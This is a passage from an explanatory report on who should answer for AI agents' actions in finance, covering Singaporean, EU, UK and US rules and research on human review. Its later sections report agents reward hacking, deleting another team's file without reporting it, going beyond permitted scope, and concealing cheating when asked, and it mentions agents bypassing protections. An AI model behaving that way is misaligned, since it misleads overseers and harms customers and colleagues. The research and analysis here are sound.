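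It still doesn't identify an accountable person, because each of the four groups contains several people, and responsibility can be as hard to trace within a product team as along a supply chain. PwC Singapore, which contributed a case study, went further. It built a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports, and divided accountability for it among a "use case owner", a technology risk team, the unit that built the system, and the specialists who review each draft. The use case owner confirms that the system serves a legitimate business purpose and remains accountable for its responsible use, including proper human oversight. This role is very close to that of an agent owner in the sense used here. It carries fairly little risk at PwC, because the agents only write drafts and a professional checks each one before anybody relies on it, whereas the owner of the refund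 agent would have to answer for money that had already left the bank.

IMDA adds a rule of thumb about delegation that would be worth having in any sector. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than he or she has, and the organisation should record the delegation clearly. If the refunds manager may approve payments of up to £300, she should not be able to set up an agent that pays £500. Somebody with a higher limit would have to do it, and the record would show who. An organisation that applied this rule consistently would have a named person behind each agent's powers, even if it had not set out to appoint owners.

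### A checkpoint between the decision and the payment

Dividing responsibilities among people does not stop a particular payment. To address that problem, MAS and a group of financial and technology companies proposed a design called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) in a white paper of 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while the agent is working. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reports that the paper includes case studies involving Ant Financial, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, in areas including corporate banking, wealth management and insurance.

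SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent must declare what it proposes to do, and the checkpoint assesses the proposal and compares it with what the institution has authorised. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework also sets out how institutions can trigger human review and record decisions before the agent acts on them. It is meant for agents that take actions themselves, such as initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

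For the £480 refund, the agent would declare two actions, a payment and a change to the customer's record. The payment is under the £500 limit, so a simple limit check would let it through. Only a checkpoint that examined the account independently could detect that the customer did owe the charge. The bank could, however, set the checkpoint to hold every change to a record for a person to approve. If one refund in ten involves such a change, that makes 200 approvals a day, which at two minutes each would take six hours and 40 minutes, roughly one clerk's working day. The bank would then have an action approver for its most troublesome errors without needing one for all 2,000 refunds.

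The design therefore makes explicit duties easier to carry out. Banks and payment companies have already described how to build in a named approver for certain kinds of action, should a regulator ask for one. But SAFR itself imposes no duty on anyone, and a vendor would be wrong to tell a bank that MAS requires SAFR checkpoints. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will contain.

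### The EU's duty to assign a person

Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems in their work, to assign human oversight of "high-risk" systems to natural persons, meaning individual people and not companies or departments. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and deployers must give them the support they need.

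"Authority" is probably the most demanding of these words. An employee who monitors loan decisions but must ask another department before stopping the system arguably doesn't have it. The Act also requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, disregard its output and halt it.

The Act still falls some way short of named accountability because it assigns oversight to a person but leaves the consequences with the organisation. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act sets no penalty for the person the deployer chose to oversee the system. Nor must the deployer register that person with a regulator in advance, as a British bank must for its senior managers. The overseer must be trained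 and close to the system, though the regulator may never need to know their name, whereas an executive registered with a UK regulator may never have seen the AI system.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and insurers keep them with the records that financial services law already requires. In general, the logs need not show which person reviewed a result, but for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, they must identify the people who verified the match. The EU's legislators were therefore able to require a name for each decision, but did so only for this unusually sensitive use.

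None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### Why the refund agent falls outside the Act's list

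Even after those dates, most back-office work by agents will fall outside the high-risk duties. Annex III classifies systems by purpose, and whether a system acts without human approval makes little difference. The following is a plain reading of the list, and a court might draw some lines differently.

| What the agent does | High-risk under the EU list? |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether a person is creditworthy and approves a loan | Yes |
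| Assesses risk or sets the price for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Prices car or home insurance | No |
| Decides for a public authority who is eligible for health care or benefits | Yes |
| Blocks a card payment as suspected fraud | No, because the credit entry excludes fraud detection |
| Pays or refuses a claim for a private health insurer | Probably not, because the entry covers risk assessment and pricing |
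| Edits a batch record in a medicines factory | No |
| Refunds £480 and amends the customer's record | No |

So if a bank in Dublin used the refund agent, Article 26 would not require the bank to assign anyone to oversee it. Even if the agent paid out £1 million in a day and rewrote hundreds of records, the Act would attach fewer duties to it than to a system that scored a single application for a €500 overdraft. The legislators were worried about harm to people's safety and fundamental rights, and a customer who wrongly receives £480 has not suffered much. They did not write the list to protect the integrity of regulated records.

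The false record could still come under the Act if a high-risk system later uses it. Suppose the bank's credit scoring system reads a note in the customer's file saying that the bank had wrongly charged them. Credit scoring is high-risk, and a deployer that controls the data going into such a system must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The bank would also have to assign a competent person to oversee the credit system, and that person might spend a lot of time investigating errors introduced by an agent that nobody was required to oversee.

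Supporters of explicit duties could conclude from this that the list should be longer, or that the duty should depend on what a system can do, such as moving money or altering a regulated record, as well as on its purpose. Judging from the refund example alone, the second seems better to me.

 That rule would cover the refund agent and leave out a great many harmless ones.

### What the international bodies add

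Two international bodies have pushed national regulators in the same direction, though neither can impose binding rules on firms. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, warned that autonomous AI introduces risks that can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

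The faster an agent acts, the more quickly its owner needs to be able to stop it. If the refund agent runs around the clock and starts to go wrong at six on a Friday evening, it will have made about 5,250 refunds by nine on Monday morning, worth up to £2.6 million. Even if the bank has clearly recorded the owner's name, she can do very little to prevent this if she works office hours and needs a committee's permission to stop the agent.

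The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate the world's securities markets, had earlier given more specific advice about who should be responsible. Its 2021 guidance on AI advised regulators to consider requiring firms to designate senior managers responsible for overseeing how AI is developed, tested, deployed and monitored. Those managers should designate a suitably senior individual or group to sign off the first deployment and any substantial update. If the bank had followed this advice, someone might have had to sign off the March update, provided the bank knew about it and considered it substantial. IOSCO's 2026 supervisory toolkit is also an aid for regulators and does not bind firms unless a national regulator acts on it.

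### Whether detailed duties would last

Critics of explicit duties object that they go out of date quickly, and the history of IMDA's framework gives this objection some support. The framework first appeared in January 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2026), and IMDA issued a revised version on 20 May and updated that version on 5 June. A voluntary framework can change this often without much harm. If a binding rule changed as often, firms would spend their time rewriting procedures, but if it stayed the same, they would have to follow requirements written for older agents.

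They also expect box-ticking. Suppose a regulator requires a named owner for every agent, and a bank with 300 agents names the same operations manager for all of them. The bank would meet the requirement, but its agents would be no better supervised than before. Even if the manager spent her whole 40-hour week on them, she would have eight minutes for each. Compliance also costs money. Conventus Law judged the MAS draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but still detailed enough that institutions in Singapore would probably have to do major compliance work.

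MAS's answer is guidance based on principles, which its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, said institutions can apply proportionately as AI evolves, according to Fintech News Singapore. The draft guidelines proposed judging each AI use by its impact if it fails, its complexity, and how far the institution relies on it without human involvement, as Chambers explains. An agent that summarises complaints for a clerk would score low on reliance and the refund agent would score high, so the bank should expect to do more to manage the refund agent.

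MAS also keeps much of the practical detail out of the guidelines. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms helped develop a toolkit on managing AI risk, which MAS published in March 2026. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes the toolkit's handbook of practical guidance and case studies. The industry can revise a handbook when the technology changes without altering the expectations on boards.

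This is a good answer to the complaint about ageing, but it concedes part of the original case, because a regulator that leaves more room for judgment spells out less. A bank that must decide for itself what is proportionate is guessing again, though with better guidance.

The two aims conflict less over who answers for an agent than over how to test one. IMDA's list of the main changes in its May revision included newer technical protocols, a finer division of the supply chain, and more practices to stop people from trusting agents too readily, but it did not include the division of work inside the deploying organisation. Four months is a short trial, but this fits the idea that a duty to name someone, and to give that person the power to stop the agent, would go out of date more slowly than a duty to test the agent in a particular way. Such a duty would still have to deal with the manager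 who owns 300 agents, perhaps by requiring owners to show they have the time and knowledge for the job. MAS could ask the industry about such a requirement in its 2027 consultation.

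## The view that the organisation should answer, not a named individual

When one operations manager is listed as the owner of 300 agents, it strengthens the argument that regulators should stop naming individuals altogether. People who hold this view think the bank should answer to regulators and customers for its refund agent, and should decide for itself whom to discipline or dismiss. They don't object to a register of agent owners, as long as it stays internal and exposes nobody on it to a personal fine or a ban.

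### Why the bank is the obvious party to answer

The bank decided to replace its clerks with the agent, picked the vendor and set the £500 limit, probably over a series of meetings in which no one person made the whole decision. If the agent costs £2 million a year less than the clerks did, nearly all of that saving goes to the bank's shareholders, and it seems fair that whoever gains from a risk should also bear the losses.

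The bank is also better able to pay for losses than an individual. If the agent malfunctioned over a weekend and paid out £2.6 million of other people's money, an executive earning £400,000 a year would need six and a half years' gross salary to cover it. An executive's name is of little use to customers who want compensation because a false entry in their records lost them a mortgage.

The organisation also controls the budget for safeguards. Suppose better testing would cost £400,000 a year and prevent £1 million of harm. A bank that must pay for all the harm would save £600,000 by testing, so it has a good reason to test even if no regulator tells it to. The refunds manager may see the same problem but have no authority to spend £400,000. If a regulator punishes her, the bank can appoint another manager and leave the budget unchanged.

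The retail executive is a harder case because she has a budget. The argument against holding her personally accountable is that her incentives differ from the bank's. Suppose the agent's savings would add £20,000 to her bonus, but she sees a 1% chance that it will go wrong badly enough to end her career. That would cost her £3 million in future earnings, so her expected loss is £30,000, which is more than the bonus, and she refuses the agent. The bank misses out on savings of £2 million a year, and customers may lose too if the clerks make more mistakes than the agent would. A cautious person might also turn down her job, leaving it to someone who worries less about what agents can do.

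This part of the case depends heavily on the numbers. If the chance of disaster is 0.5%, her expected loss falls to £15,000 and she accepts the agent. The evidence from Mills also weakens this part of the case slightly, since none of the firms that responded to him asked for lighter personal liability. If fear of sanctions were driving away good executives or blocking profitable agents, some firm would probably have mentioned the problem.

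### Data protection law already works this way

The best existing model for organisational accountability is data protection law, which applies to the refund agent because customer records are personal data. The law puts most of its duties on the "controller". *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes controllers as the main decision makers, with overall control over why and how personal data are processed. To be accountable, an organisation must comply with the law and be able to demonstrate that it does.

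The bank is the controller for the refund agent. The vendor is probably a "processor", which handles data on the controller's instructions and has narrower duties. If the agent puts false entries in customers' files, the bank has to answer for the inaccuracy. The ICO can fine the bank up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and customers who suffer damage can claim compensation.

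A controller can be an individual, such as a self-employed accountant, but an employee who handles data for an employer is not one. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them and monitors compliance. The organisation gives the officer's contact details to the ICO, so there is a named individual, but that person is not personally responsible if the organisation breaks the rules. A bill that lapsed before the 2024 general election would have replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual" from senior management, a role much closer to that of an accountable senior manager. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not include this change.

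Individuals can commit data protection offences, for example by knowingly taking personal data without the controller's consent, and directors can also be guilty of a company's offence if they allowed it through neglect. An agent's misreading of an account is unlikely to involve either kind of offence.

The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (13 November 2026) applies this model to agents in online advertising, using existing law and adding no rules. It concludes that agents create no new set of data protection requirements, and that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent run a campaign. It also finds that organisations depend more on their suppliers for assurance, and need evidence about data sources, responsibilities and controls instead of relying on labels or contracts alone. A bank could reasonably read this as a warning about its own vendor.

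### The Information Commissioner's statement on autonomy

On 8 October 2026, the ICO announced that it was extending its scrutiny of AI developers to agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). He was responding partly to reports that agents had bypassed protections and entered outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

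The statement was about organisations throughout. Ten companies, among them Google, Meta and OpenAI, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The ICO had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent agent testing and deployment. It had also opened formal investigations into two companies over the Grok AI system. The warning that autonomy is no excuse therefore means that a bank can't blame its agent, but it doesn't address whether the bank's executives are personally accountable.

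On the same day, the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. The 37-page call sets out how the ICO interprets current law but is not binding, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. The responses will inform the ICO's guidance and a planned statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The code will carry more weight because the ICO takes statutory codes into account when enforcing the law.

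The ICO's requests for evidence give some idea of what the code might cover. Rijo (2026) counts 30 in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, and five concern accountability. In one of these, the ICO asks what developers should tell deployers so that the parties can work out who is a controller and who is a processor. Under data security, it asks about logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions and would reveal tampering. This information and these logs would help to establish which company's agent wrote a false record, but they would not identify a responsible person inside the company unless the company had separately linked the agent to one.

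### The joint statement by four regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four UK regulators behind the earlier discussion paper on agents: the ICO, the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October they published a joint statement about personal AI agents, which act for consumers. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as covering the regulators' work in this area and how existing legal frameworks apply. On 16 November they followed it with a letter to ministers, which the DRCF (2026) says includes their expectations of firms that bring these products to market. Those expectations apply to firms, and neither of the DRCF's descriptions mentions a named individual.

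It is harder to hold the organisation alone responsible for a personal agent, because the person who deploys it may be a customer. Suppose a customer asks her own agent to reclaim some bank charges, and it invents 40 disputes. The bank didn't choose the agent and earns nothing from it. The customer chose it but can't inspect it, and the company that sold it may not know about the disputes. The simple argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it chose the agent, profits from it and can pay, but no one party here meets all three conditions. Regulators could still put the duty on the seller.

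### When several organisations share control

"The organisation" can be ambiguous even when the agent is used inside a bank. In January 2026 the ICO wrote that organisations remain responsible for the compliance of agents that they "develop, deploy or integrate". That could include the company that built the refund agent, the bank that runs it and a contractor that connected it to the payment system. The four regulators' earlier paper also suggested separate roles for different organisations. As ICAEW summarises it, model providers might build the means to log actions and shut an agent down in an emergency, system providers might adapt these to particular risks, and deployers might run the oversight and reporting.

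Data protection law can treat organisations that decide together why and how to process personal data as "joint controllers", but it is difficult to decide when this applies. In the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the regulator accepts that a company deploying a "closed-access" model, which customers can use only through its developer's service, may lack meaningful control over everything the model does with data. The developer and deployer are more likely to be joint controllers if they keep shared objectives or influence once the model is in use.

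If the bank's vendor can change the refund agent's instructions overnight, and uses the bank's customer data to improve its own product, the bank and the vendor may well be joint controllers. This weakens one of the main advantages of organisational liability, that outsiders needn't investigate who did what. A customer still has at least one solvent company to claim against. But the ICO may have to examine contracts and technical settings before it knows which company to hold responsible for a particular failure, though this is still easier than establishing what individual employees knew at the time.

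### What California's AB 316 settles

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously, as Baker McKenzie explains.

Suppose the refund agent works for a bank in California and wrongly records that a customer missed three payments. Another lender sees the record and refuses her a mortgage. If she sues, neither the bank nor the vendor can escape liability by showing that no employee told the agent to make the entry.

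AB 316 still leaves the bank other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which is the share of blame that belongs to someone else. The bank could argue that the lender would have refused the mortgage anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the vendor was mostly to blame. The foreseeability argument may bring back some of the forbidden defence. "Nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is a different legal claim from "the agent did this by itself", but a bank could use much the same evidence for both.

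AB 316 makes it harder for everyone to blame the software, but leaves the choice between organisational and personal accountability unchanged. It doesn't create a right to sue, set a standard of care for companies that run agents, or specify how the bank and the vendor should split the damages. The customer must still prove her case under the ordinary law. She could in principle sue an individual who had used the AI, because the statute refers to any defendant, but it doesn't require companies to identify a responsible person in advance.

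Older American law also supports holding the organisation responsible. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 provides that a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, which can be a company. Ordinary agency law may also bind a company to what its representatives appear to have authority to do. Baker McKenzie suggests that courts may therefore look at how a company presented its AI agent's authority to others. If the bank's website tells customers that the agent can settle disputes, and the agent promises one of them £700, the bank may have trouble relying on an internal £500 limit that the customer couldn't have known about. Neither E-SIGN nor agency law requires the bank to name an employee.

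### The June 2026 executive order

The US president's executive order of June 2026, sometimes mentioned alongside these laws, has little to do with governance inside a bank. Its provision on agents directs the Department of Justice to prioritise enforcing federal criminal law against AI-enabled hacking. According to Baker McKenzie, such hacking includes using agents "to unlawfully access data or information" for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

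Prosecutors can charge individuals as well as companies, so the order could put a named person on trial. But the charge would be for that person's own crime, such as sending an agent to steal customer records, and not for supervising an agent badly. The order gives the refunds manager no new duty and doesn't tell banks to appoint anyone. A vendor that cites it as a reason to buy an agent register is greatly overstating what it requires.

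The boundary between hacking and ordinary use is not always clear. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that logged into customers' accounts and disguised its activity as human browsing. A district court found that the marketplace would probably succeed under computer-access laws and ordered that the agent stop, even though customers had given it permission. The order is on hold during an appeal, but for now companies whose agents work inside other companies' systems can't safely assume that a customer's consent is enough.

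### Brokers have named supervisors, but agents don't

US brokerage firms have a stronger form of personal responsibility. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates them. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed what the user intended, and take so many steps that firms struggle to trace how the agents reached a result. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The report creates no new obligations.

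FINRA's Rule 3110, which is binding and predates AI agents, requires a firm to maintain a system of supervision and leaves final responsibility for it with the firm. But the firm must also designate qualified supervisors, called registered principals, for each type of business it conducts, and FINRA can discipline them personally if they fail to supervise properly. Of the American rules considered here, this one goes furthest in placing responsibility on individuals within the organisation.

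FINRA's rule also requires a firm to assign every registered person, such as a broker, to a particular supervisor, but an AI agent is not a registered person. If a firm replaces ten brokers with an agent that submits orders, ten assignments disappear and the rule doesn't require a new one. The principal in charge of that type of business must still supervise it, so the position is similar to that of the retail executive in the UK, though FINRA's principals can be considerably more junior.

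### American bank guidance leaves agents out

For US banks, the guidance on model risk is the natural precedent. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the best-known version in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted it. That version described a "model owner" with ultimate accountability for how a model is used and how well it performs. The role was a ready-made template for an agent owner, though a bank could give it to a business unit instead of a named person.

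In April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 model risk guidance. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly, so it doesn't establish who should own an American bank's refund agent. The bank must still operate safely and obey consumer law, and it may choose to apply the guidance to its agents anyway. Both versions are supervisory guidance and don't have the force of a rule.

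The US agencies can ban or fine individual bankers for serious misconduct under other powers, but they have no general equivalent of the UK's Statements of Responsibilities. They may therefore have to establish after a failure which executive was responsible. A supporter of organisational liability could be fairly comfortable with this arrangement, since the bank usually answers for failures and individuals answer only for conduct that was plainly their own.

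### When a fine costs less than a safeguard

The main reply to this argument is Mills's worry that a firm can treat fines as a cost of business. The bank had good reason to spend £400,000 on testing only because it would pay for the full £1 million of harm. If the harm comes to light only one time in five, the bank's expected bill falls to £200,000, and it saves money by not testing. Testing would then be worthwhile only if fines and compensation together exceeded £2 million each time the bank was caught.

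False records have this problem because they harm customers, many of whom will never learn why a lender turned them down. The bank may therefore hear about only a small fraction of the harm. Wrong refunds don't have this problem, because the bank loses the money itself and has a strong reason to stop them.

Defenders of organisational liability can answer that regulators should raise the fines, which UK law already allows. A bank with a turnover of £5 billion could face a data protection fine of up to £200 million, a hundred times the amount needed in this example. If banks still skimp on testing, the reason may be that the ICO detects too few breaches and imposes fines that are too small, and it could improve both without naming an individual.

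A bigger fine still has two weaknesses. It does little to a small vendor with no assets, which can go out of business. It also falls on shareholders, perhaps years later, when the executive who cut the testing budget may have collected her bonus and left. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a version of the second point in a 1993 article on corporate liability. A firm that faces large fines will press its employees to be careful, but roughly the worst it can do to them is dismiss them. Where dismissal is too mild a threat, as it might be for an executive close to retirement, a state penalty on the individual can provide a stronger deterrent.

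That is a good argument for keeping some personal sanctions in reserve. It supports naming senior executives much better than naming the refunds manager. Losing her job is already a serious threat to her, and she didn't control the budget.

How much personal sanctions add is an empirical question. It would help to know whether firms penalised over automated systems had saved more by omitting safeguards than they later paid in fines and compensation, and whether they and their competitors then spent more on safeguards. If that spending rose, fines on organisations are working. If the same firms keep paying for the same kind of failure while their testing budgets stay flat, critics are right that firms treat fines as a cost of business.

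Comparing sectors would be more direct. A UK bank and a UK online retailer could run the same refund agent under the same data protection law, but only the bank has a senior manager whom a financial regulator can sanction. Researchers could compare how many false records each agent writes per 10,000 refunds and how quickly each firm stops an agent that goes wrong. The banks might do better because supervisors visit them more often, so a difference wouldn't prove that naming a manager caused it. The Senior Managers Regime applied to banks before insurers and other financial firms, which allows a cleaner test of whether personal accountability changes conduct, though not of whether it improves the control of agents.

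Any assessment of named accountability also has to count the useful agents that nobody deployed. Rijo notes that the ICO's call for evidence asked organisations whether uncertainty about data protection had delayed or stopped their deployments. The answers will show something about how legal risk to an organisation affects its decisions. Finding out whether personal liability deters deployment further would require asking executives a similar question about their own exposure, preferably in confidence, and checking their answers against the agents their firms turned down.

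## Whether a named person can control what an agent does

It is fair to blame the refunds manager or the retail executive for a false record only if she could have prevented it. Critics of named accountability doubt that she could. They think the people in charge of automated systems often have a title and a screen but very little control, and that naming them makes the system look safer than it is.

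### The nearest human takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, gave this worry its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system the human operator may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew had less than five minutes to understand the emergency. Years of flying with automation had given them little chance to practise for it. Public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, which were serious, although other people had designed the job that left them badly prepared.

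At the bank, the person most likely to end up in this position is a clerk who approves refunds. Her name is on the file, and she is much easier to question than a model developer in another country.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and concludes that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they legitimise systems that agencies perhaps should never have adopted. An agency can answer any complaint about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would still allow human oversight, but he wants agencies to produce evidence that it works before they rely on it.

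The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four problems in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- In a culpability gap, harm occurs but nobody deserves blame, because nobody intended it, foresaw it or could have prevented it.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people who built or used the system can't explain its behaviour to those it affected.
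- In a public accountability gap, officials can't give the public an adequate account of a decision.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who could prevent harm don't know that this is their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

Naming the retail executive helps with some of these gaps more than others. If the FCA asks about the refunds, somebody now has to reply, which is the private-sector version of public accountability. She also has a reason to get the agent tested, so the active responsibility gap may shrink. But naming her doesn't help explain why the agent misread an account. And if nobody could have prevented the error, blaming her only hides the culpability gap.

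Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the gaps can be avoided. They want designers to keep systems responsive to human reasons and to make sure that at least one person in the chain understands the system and accepts responsibility for it.

*The three-year test* (Shabad, 2026) sets a more demanding standard. Shabad writes that "accountability and agency travel together", meaning that a person can answer for a decision only if they made it, understood the context and could have chosen differently. His test is whether a senior leader could defend, without notes, the reasoning behind a significant decision made three years earlier. He cites the Danish regulator's finding that Danske Bank had documented its decisions so poorly that its boards could not answer some of the regulator's questions.

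Taken literally, this would rule out much of the accountability that existed before AI. An executive with 500 clerks did not decide any refund herself, and people made the decisions at Danske. But she set the clerks' limits and arranged how their work would be checked. Shabad's test is more reasonable if it applies to decisions of that kind. The executive should be able to say in 2029 why the refund agent could pay £500 without approval in 2026, even if she has never heard of the customer who received £480.

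### One hundred hours of checking a day

Suppose the bank requires a person to approve every refund. A clerk might need three minutes to open the account, read about the disputed charge and decide whether the customer owes it. At that rate, 2,000 refunds a day would take 100 hours, or 12.5 eight-hour shifts without breaks. The bank would need thirteen clerks to check the agent's work, one more than it had before if the agent replaced twelve.

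The bank is more likely to assign three people. Each would have to approve about 667 refunds in a shift, or one every 43 seconds. That is enough time to check that the amount is under £500 and the customer exists, but not to find out whether the customer owed the charge. Or the three could together give 480 refunds the full three minutes each and approve the other 1,520 at a glance.

Suppose the agent writes 20 false records a day, a proper check catches 90% of them, and a glance catches 10%. The three clerks would then catch about six a day and approve the other fourteen. Anyone who later opened one of those files would see that a clerk had authorised the mistake, but not that she had only a few seconds to check it. The bank would be paying the three clerks to act as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the agent's errors.

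The same three clerks could do much better if they checked only the changes to customers' records. At the earlier estimate of 200 changes a day, they could spend just over seven minutes on each, and all 20 false records would be among those they checked. The figures are therefore a strong argument against requiring approval for every action, but not against requiring it for the few that matter most.

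### What people miss when they review AI output

More time helps only if reviewers use it to disagree with the machine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, while those who received some bad advice scored 73.3%, although they were free to reject it.

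Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong.

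The design of the reviewing job also affects how many errors people catch. Jacob Beck and colleagues, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. Those who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many office systems unintentionally discourage rejection in the same way, because approving takes one click and rejecting means filling in a form. A bank that wants its clerks to reject bad refunds should make rejection at least as easy as approval.

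None of these experiments followed paid staff through months of approving an agent's actions, and the planted errors were far more common than a bank would tolerate. Reviewers probably miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. The refund agent's false records also turn up in 1% of cases. Sending clerks only the 200 record changes would raise that rate to one in ten, which is another reason to do it.

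Data on how people use agents at work support the same conclusion, but they need careful interpretation. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of its permission requests. We can't tell from an approval rate alone whether people review requests carefully or click without looking. Even a perfect reviewer of the refund agent would approve about 99% of its record-keeping, because about 99% of it is right.

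Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the terms of the autonomy spectrum, they seem to have moved from approving to observing, and kept some control by stepping in. This may work less well for a bank, which can't always recover a payment, than for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit.

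A bank can measure how well its clerks review refunds by planting known errors among them and counting how many the clerks find, as airports do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If the clerks miss fifteen out of twenty, the approval step gives the bank little control over what the agent does. Green wants this sort of evidence from anyone who relies on human oversight.

### When the agent's work is made to look right

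Reviewing an agent's work is harder if the agent can pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose the bank judges its refund agent by how quickly it closes complaints. The agent could refund every disputed charge under £500 and amend each record to say that the bank was at fault. A clerk who compared each refund with the amended record would find that they matched.

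The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each model attempts every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

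Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates for 20 models, including 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat when handling 2,000 refunds a day, because the scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat that most refunds presumably don't. But they are useful for comparing models. The executive or vendor who chose the refund agent's model may have had more influence over its behaviour than a clerk could have by reviewing its output.

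Asking the agent what it did is not a reliable check either. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a task or taking an action the rules prohibit. AISI counted cases with an automated monitor, which may have missed some, so it treats the results as lower bounds.

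### When several agents share the work

The bank might also split the refund job among several agents, one to read the complaint, another to examine the account and a third to amend the record. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

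Each team had one project manager and eight programmers, all AI agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

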